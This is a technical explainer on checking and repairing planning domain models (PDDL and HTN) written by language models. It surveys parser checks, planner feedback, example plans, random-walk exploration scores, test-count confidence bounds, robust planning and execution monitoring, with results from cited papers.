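Someone who asks a language model for a domain model rarely has a trusted model of the same domain to compare it with. Some checks that don't require one use only the generated files, while others need example plans, an environment where actions can run, or a person who knows the domain.

### Checks that need only the files

A parser and a type checker catch missing brackets, misspelt variables and type errors, such as a package where a schema requires a truck. A file can pass both checks and still contain actions that don't fit together, for example because one requires a fact that no other action produces.

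In *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024) built a program that looks for such gaps. GPT-4 writes the domain and the problem together in JSON because its training data contained far more JSON than PDDL. The program then checks for 15 types of error and returns each one it finds to GPT-4 with suggested repairs. The table shows how the detected errors were distributed.

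| Error type | Share of detected errors |
|---|---|
| Predicate used with the wrong types | 37.25% |
| Parameter missing from the action's declaration | 26.27% |
| Type in place of a name, or an undefined type or object | 14.62% |
| Missing parameters | 6.66% |
| Arguments that don't match the predicate's definition | 5.56% |
| Starting fact that no action requires | 1.47% |
| Goal fact that no action produces | 0.16% |
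| Eight other types, such as duplicate names | 8.01% |

Most of these are bookkeeping errors. Only the checks for unused starting facts and unproducible goals test how the actions fit the problem, and together they account for 1.6% of the total. The percentages cover only errors the program can detect, so they don't show how many others remained.

The check for unused starting facts can expose a missing precondition. If drive doesn't require sameCity(s, d) but the starting state lists sameCity(depot, shop), the program reports that no action needs that fact. But one of the suggested repairs is to delete the fact. If GPT-4 does that, the warning disappears, but trucks can still drive to any city. The program also gives no warning if another action requires sameCity.

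Once these checks pass, a planner tries to solve the problem. If it can't, the program looks for preconditions that no action makes true and that the starting state doesn't contain. This is how it would find hasFuel in the example where drive requires fuel that no truck has. If the planner succeeds, the program reports any actions that the plan didn't use. Smirnov and colleagues ran the procedure five times in each of five domains:

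| Domain | Errors at first (mean) | Correction rounds (mean) | Runs with an unreachable goal | Actions used in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.4 | 2.4 | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Pizza | 33.2 | 3.2 | 0 of 5 | 48% |
| Logistics | 40.6 | 4.2 | 0 of 5 | 50% |
| Household robot | 23.4 | 5.4 | 1 of 5 | 82% |
| Tyreworld | 119 | 9.4 | 4 of 5 | 33% |

Every logistics run produced a plan, but on average the plans used only half of the generated actions. An unused action can be harmless, since a delivery within one city needs no aeroplane, but it can also mean that a later action lacks a precondition. For example, if unloadTruck doesn't require the package to be in the truck, the planner can skip loading it. Smirnov and colleagues attribute the low usage to GPT-4 leaving out dependencies between actions. They rely on a human reviewer to check the meaning of the actions, and report that correcting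 a sample of the files took minutes, compared with hours for writing a domain from scratch.

### What a planner's verdict exposes

A planner can find a plan even when the domain model is wrong, so finding one is weak evidence that the model is correct. In *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024) deleted random terms from the preconditions and effects in correct domain files for 15 domains, then gave the results to a planner with the correct problem files. The planner failed to find a plan in only 14% of cases on average after one deletion, and in about 30% after three.

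The paper presents these figures as evidence that small mistakes can stop a planner. In the other 86% of cases, the planner returned a plan from a damaged file and gave no warning. Those cases matter more to someone who uses the planner as a check, although some of the plans would still work. The low detection rate makes sense because, with positive conditions, only deleting an add effect is a restrictive error.

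Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about planner feedback in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*. Their system writes problem files for domains it is given. When parsing or planning fails, the system sends the error messages back to the language model. They write that missing objects, misused predicates and incomplete starting facts can make a file invalid or unsolvable, and that these failures are "reliably exposed by planner-based validation and solving".

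The claim is literally correct, because the validator rejects an invalid file and the planner fails on an unsolvable one. But it doesn't cover faults that leave the file solvable, and the loop stops as soon as the planner finds a plan.

The loop can also damage a correct file. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a logistics file lacks a connection between two locations, and the feedback leads the language model to add it. But suppose the depot and the shop really are in different cities, so the correct file has no solution. The loop still treats the lack of a plan as a mistake to repair. Adding sameCity(depot, shop) makes the problem solvable and ends the loop, but no truck can carry out the resulting plan. The tests couldn't reveal this danger because Jiang and colleagues drew them from problems that a planner had already solved.

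Most of the measured improvement also came from fine-tuning, which raised the share of Llama 3.1-8B's parseable files that were solvable from 9.7% to 80.1%. Adding the feedback loop raised it to 80.7%.

### A faulty domain that passes

The two-package problem shows how far a bad domain file can get. Its only error is that drive doesn't delete the truck's old location.

| Check | Result | Reason |
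|---|---|---|
| Parser and type checker | Pass | Every name has a declaration and the right type |
| Consistency checks | Pass | Actions require every kind of starting fact and produce every kind of goal fact |
| Reachability and use of actions | Pass | The planner reaches the goal with a plan that uses all three schemas |
| VAL, on the planner's plan | Pass | The five-action plan is valid in the faulty model |
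| VAL, on the dispatcher's six-action plan | Pass | The extra drive is also valid in the faulty model |
| VAL, on a five-action plan known to fail | Error exposed | VAL accepts a plan that it should reject |
| Running the five-action plan | Error exposed | The truck isn't at the depot for the last unload |

Smirnov and colleagues treat a domain as valid for its problem when the plan uses all the generated actions, so this one would pass their whole procedure. A program given the rule that a truck is in only one place at a time could find the error without running anything. But somebody would have to supply that rule, because the domain file doesn't imply it.

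### Plans known to work and plans known to fail

Plans known to work or fail provide outside knowledge for checking the domain model, and VAL can test them quickly. If the problem file is correct, the model is too restrictive when VAL rejects a plan known to work, and too permissive when it accepts one known to fail. A delivery company, for example, has thousands of working plans in its records. Failing plans are scarcer, because someone has to have made the mistake or thought of it.

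A program can also use example plans to repair the model. *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) describes a program that searches for the smallest set of changes that makes a known-good plan valid. It repaired all but one of the flawed domains in its test set within a second.

The smallest repair isn't always the right one. Suppose drive has a superfluous precondition, hasFuel(t), which invalidates a known-good plan to load a truck, drive it and unload it. Removing the precondition makes the plan valid with one change. Giving loadTruck the add effect hasFuel(t) also makes it valid with one change, but then loading a package refuels the truck.

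Using known-good plans to repair a model can also make it too permissive. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) repairs a domain by removing a condition or an effect, or by adding an effect. As long as conditions are positive, every such change that helps a rejected plan pass makes the model more permissive. If the mistake was a sameCity fact missing from the problem file, a repair program that can edit only the domain file may remove the sameCity precondition from drive. The known-good plan then passes, but so do plans that drive to unreachable cities.

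*Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses plans that are known to be bad. For each one, the user states which action fails. In robotics, a motion planner can supply this information by reporting that the arm can't reach an object. In the faulty two-package domain, the user would submit the five-action plan and mark the last unload as the failing action. Making drive delete at(t, s) is the only single change to the schemas that blocks that action without blocking an earlier one, and it is the correct repair.

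A repair program that is given a known-bad plan but no known-good plan can choose the wrong repair. Suppose the drive action lacks its sameCity precondition, and the bad plan loads a package onto a truck and drives it to another city. Adding the precondition would block the drive with one change. So would making loadTruck delete the truck's location, but then no truck could move after loading. A known-good plan that delivers a package by truck within one city rules out the second repair.

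In tests with specially designed flaws in Blocks World and Gripper, their program found every flaw. But finding a smallest repair is NP-complete, even when the model has no parameters and the only plans given are known to be bad.

A list of example plans is finite, but a domain model allows endlessly many plans. In *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, Sheng and Bercher (2026) propose stating requirements in temporal logic, which can express conditions on the order of events. For example, a rule could forbid a truck that has left the depot from loading or unloading there until it has driven back. This one rule would exclude the five-action plan and every variation of it with other trucks or packages. However, someone has to think of the rule first, just as they would have to think of a missing precondition.

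### Repairing a hierarchy

Methods are harder to repair than actions. In *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?*, Lin and Bercher (2023) studied programs that may add or delete actions in a method and change their order. Deciding whether such changes can make a list of known-good plans derivable is NP-complete. They trace the difficulty to three unknowns:

- which methods should have produced the plan
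- which action in the plan corresponds to which subtask
- which method should receive a missing action

If the user supplies the first two, a program can find deletions and changes of order in polynomial time. Finding which actions to add remains NP-hard, and the method without an unload step needs this kind of repair. Checking against known-bad plans may make the problem harder still, because the program has to confirm that no derivation of those plans remains.

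Language models are good at proposing these repairs. Lutalo and Bercher (2026) tested this in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, using methods from the 2020 planning competition after a program had randomly deleted actions from them. They gave the language model o4-mini the damaged methods and one known-good plan, with numbers in place of all the names, and asked which actions to insert. A parser then checked whether the repaired methods could produce the plan. o4-mini solved 145 of 156 cases. The better of two versions of an earlier technique, from *Modeling Assistance for Hierarchical Planning* (2024), solved 76 within the 20-minute time limit.

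This is generate-then-verify applied to a domain model, and the parser's result is reliable. But it covers only one plan, and Lutalo and Bercher don't require the repaired model to match the original. Suppose a larger task, restock, calls truckTransport and then records the delivery, but truckTransport is missing its unload step. Adding that step to the method for restock makes the known-good plan derivable, but any other task that calls truckTransport will still leave the package in the truck.

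### Running actions in an environment

Example plans test only the cases someone thought to write down, but an environment, such as a simulator, can test action sequences that nobody chose. Mahdavi and colleagues compare a generated domain with the environment it describes. Their method needs the list of objects, the actions' names and parameters, and a report of whether each action could run, but no reference file.

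Their measure is the exploration walk score. A program picks random actions that are possible in the environment and checks whether the same sequence can run in the generated model. It then does the reverse, with random sequences from the generated model. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the shares of sequences that run in each direction, averaged over all lengths up to a maximum, the score is their harmonic mean:

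$$EW = \frac{2}{1/m_1 + 1/m_2}$$

A model in which every action is always possible would have $m_1 = 1$. Most of its sequences would fail in the environment, though, so $m_2$ and the score would be close to 0.

For the single-package delivery with the faulty drive action, every action sequence that runs in the real domain also runs in the model, so $m_1 = 1$. All one-action sequences from the model run in the real domain, but only 67% of two-action sequences and 49% of three-action sequences do. Up to length three, this gives an $m_2$ of about 0.72 and a score of about 0.84. Random walks quickly expose the missing delete effect here, but the planner's own plan for this problem (load, drive, unload) works, so testing that plan alone would not have revealed the error.

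When a sequence fails, the system shows GPT-4 the actions up to the failure and a description of the state, and GPT-4 revises the domain. With several candidate files per round and the best of four runs, the generated files solved 66% of tasks across ten domains, with an average score of 0.84. With one candidate at a time, they solved 34%, and GPT-4 planning alone solved 29%. These results are for a 2023 version of GPT-4.

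The score and the success rate sometimes disagreed completely:

| Domain | Candidates | Exploration walk score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termes | One | 1.00 | 100% |
| Hiking | One | 1.00 | 0% |
| Barman | Several | 1.00 | 0% |
| Childsnack | Several | 1.00 | 0% |
| Movie | One | 0.07 | 100% |

A domain model can get a perfect score even if no tasks are solved with it, because the walks test only whether actions can run. Suppose unloadTruck should add delivered(p), a fact that appears in the goal but in no precondition. If the model omits this fact, the walks are unchanged, but any goal that includes it is unreachable. A wrong goal in the problem file also leaves the score unchanged while preventing the task from being solved. The walks were also at most ten actions long, so they would rarely reach an action that requires many earlier ones. Mahdavi and colleagues list insufficient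 exploration by random walks as a limitation.

The tests used a simulator built from a correct PDDL file as the environment. A simulator that lets trucks drive anywhere can't expose a missing sameCity precondition. Real trucks could expose it, but few companies would let a program send them on random trips. Running only planned actions, as LODGE does, requires fewer trials but tests fewer situations.

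### Reference models and expert review

With a reference model, one can run the two-way test that Huang and colleagues used on drone domains and, in simple cases, prove that the two models are equivalent. A reference model is most useful for evaluating a language model before anyone relies on it in a domain that has no reference. An older, trusted version of the same domain can also serve as the reference, because any plan on which the two versions disagree points to a change that someone should explain.

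Expert review has no fixed limit on the errors it can expose, since an expert may know any fact about trucks, but in practice it is weakest at finding omissions. Giving the expert plans as well as schemas can help. A planner can be run on awkward problems, such as an exchange of packages or a delivery that should be impossible, and the expert can look for steps that wouldn't work. Each plan the expert rejects becomes a known-bad plan that every later version of the model should also reject.

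| Check | What it needs | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and type checks | The files | Syntax errors, undeclared names, wrong types | Any wrong schema with correct syntax |
| Consistency and reachability | The files | Facts that no action uses or produces | Missing delete effects, most missing preconditions |
| Planner feedback | The files and a planner | Restrictive errors that block the goal | Permissive errors |
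| Known-good plans | Plans that work | Restrictive errors that affect those plans | Permissive errors |
| Known-bad plans | Plans that fail | Permissive errors that those plans exploit | Restrictive errors, failures nobody listed |
| Execution | A simulator or the real domain | Both kinds, in the situations reached | Situations not reached, faults in the simulator |
| Reference model | A trusted model | Both kinds | Errors in the reference |
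| Expert review | A person who knows the domain | Both kinds | Omissions the reviewer doesn't notice |

### How many successful tests are enough

Tests can't prove that a domain model is right, but they can limit how often its plans fail. Suppose a share $p$ of plans fail. The chance that $n$ independent tests all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

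If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, $n$ tests in a row would all pass less than 5% of the time. So after 300 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of plans fail. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely with real trucks.

The limit applies only to plans drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a dispatcher writes correct plans for 300 package exchanges between the depot and the shop, and the trucks carry them out without trouble. If an optimal planner with the faulty drive action then plans for the same 300 problems, all its plans fail because they rely on the error. The dispatcher's plans did not reveal this because they were not a sample of the planner's plans.

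To get a limit that covers the planner, the tester has to draw problems in the proportions in which they will occur, solve them with the same planner and settings, and run the plans. The tests must also be independent, and 300 deliveries along one route are closer to one test than to 300. If a test fails and someone repairs the domain model, the tester has to restart the count with new problems, because the repair was designed to pass the old ones. The same applies when a language model revises the domain file until all the tests succeed.

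### Planning with possible errors in mind

Some researchers accept that the model will contain errors and look for plans that survive them. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2013), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, let the author of a domain mark preconditions and effects as merely possible. With $k$ such marks there are $2^k$ complete models, one for each combination. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the models in which it succeeds:

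$$R(\pi) = \sum_{M \,:\, \pi \in Sol(M, s_0, G)} \Pr(M)$$

In the two-package problem, suppose the author gives a 50% chance that drive deletes the truck's old location and, independently, a 20% chance that unloading requires an open loading bay. Both bays start closed. The five-action plan works only if neither condition applies, so its robustness is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The six-action plan includes the drive back, so it fails only if unloading requires an open bay, and its robustness is 0.8. If the domain has an action for opening a bay, an eight-action plan that opens both works in all four models and has a robustness of 1. A planner that maximises robustness therefore chooses longer plans that an ordinary optimal planner rejects.

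The weak point is the list of possible errors. The 2011 version of *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* assumes that the real domain is one of the models the list allows. If a language model omits a delete effect from the schema, that assumption holds only if the model lists the effect as possible, and whatever caused the first omission may also cause it to leave the effect off the list.

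Later work uses examples to fill such gaps. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) generates a weighted set of candidate models and looks for the plan most likely to succeed across them. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017) describes a planner that uses records of past successful plans to make new plans more robust and reduce the work of modelling. Domain files from several language models could also serve as candidates, but any error they all shared would remain.

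### Watching the plan run

Another way to check the model is to compare its predictions with the world while the plan is running. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) treats execution as normal if the observed state after the last action equals the predicted one. Otherwise, the system may need to repair the rest of the plan. The paper also covers cases where a later task or action is predicted to fail.

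With the faulty drive action, the first mismatch in the two-package problem appears after step 2. The model predicts that the truck is at both the depot and the shop, but the truck is only at the shop. Simulating the remaining steps from the observed state shows, three actions ahead, that the final unload will fail.

The system can then plan again from the observed state, even with the same faulty model. Since that state no longer contains at(truck1, depot), the planner has to include a drive back. One of the shortest new plans works. In it, the truck unloads the first package, loads the second, drives to the depot and unloads the second package there. In other plans of the same length, the truck drives away with the first package still on board, which causes another mismatch and another round of planning. Monitoring can therefore help complete a delivery without anyone finding the error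 in drive, but the error remains in the file for later deliveries.

Monitoring execution works only if the monitor can detect the problem and someone can still undo it. Suppose the package contains vaccines that need refrigeration, and the language model left out the precondition that the truck is refrigerated. If the domain has no facts about temperature, every observed state matches its prediction, with the package first in the truck and then at the shop. The vaccines spoil on the way without triggering an alarm. A thermometer would detect the failure, but the vaccines may already be ruined by the time its reading is too high.
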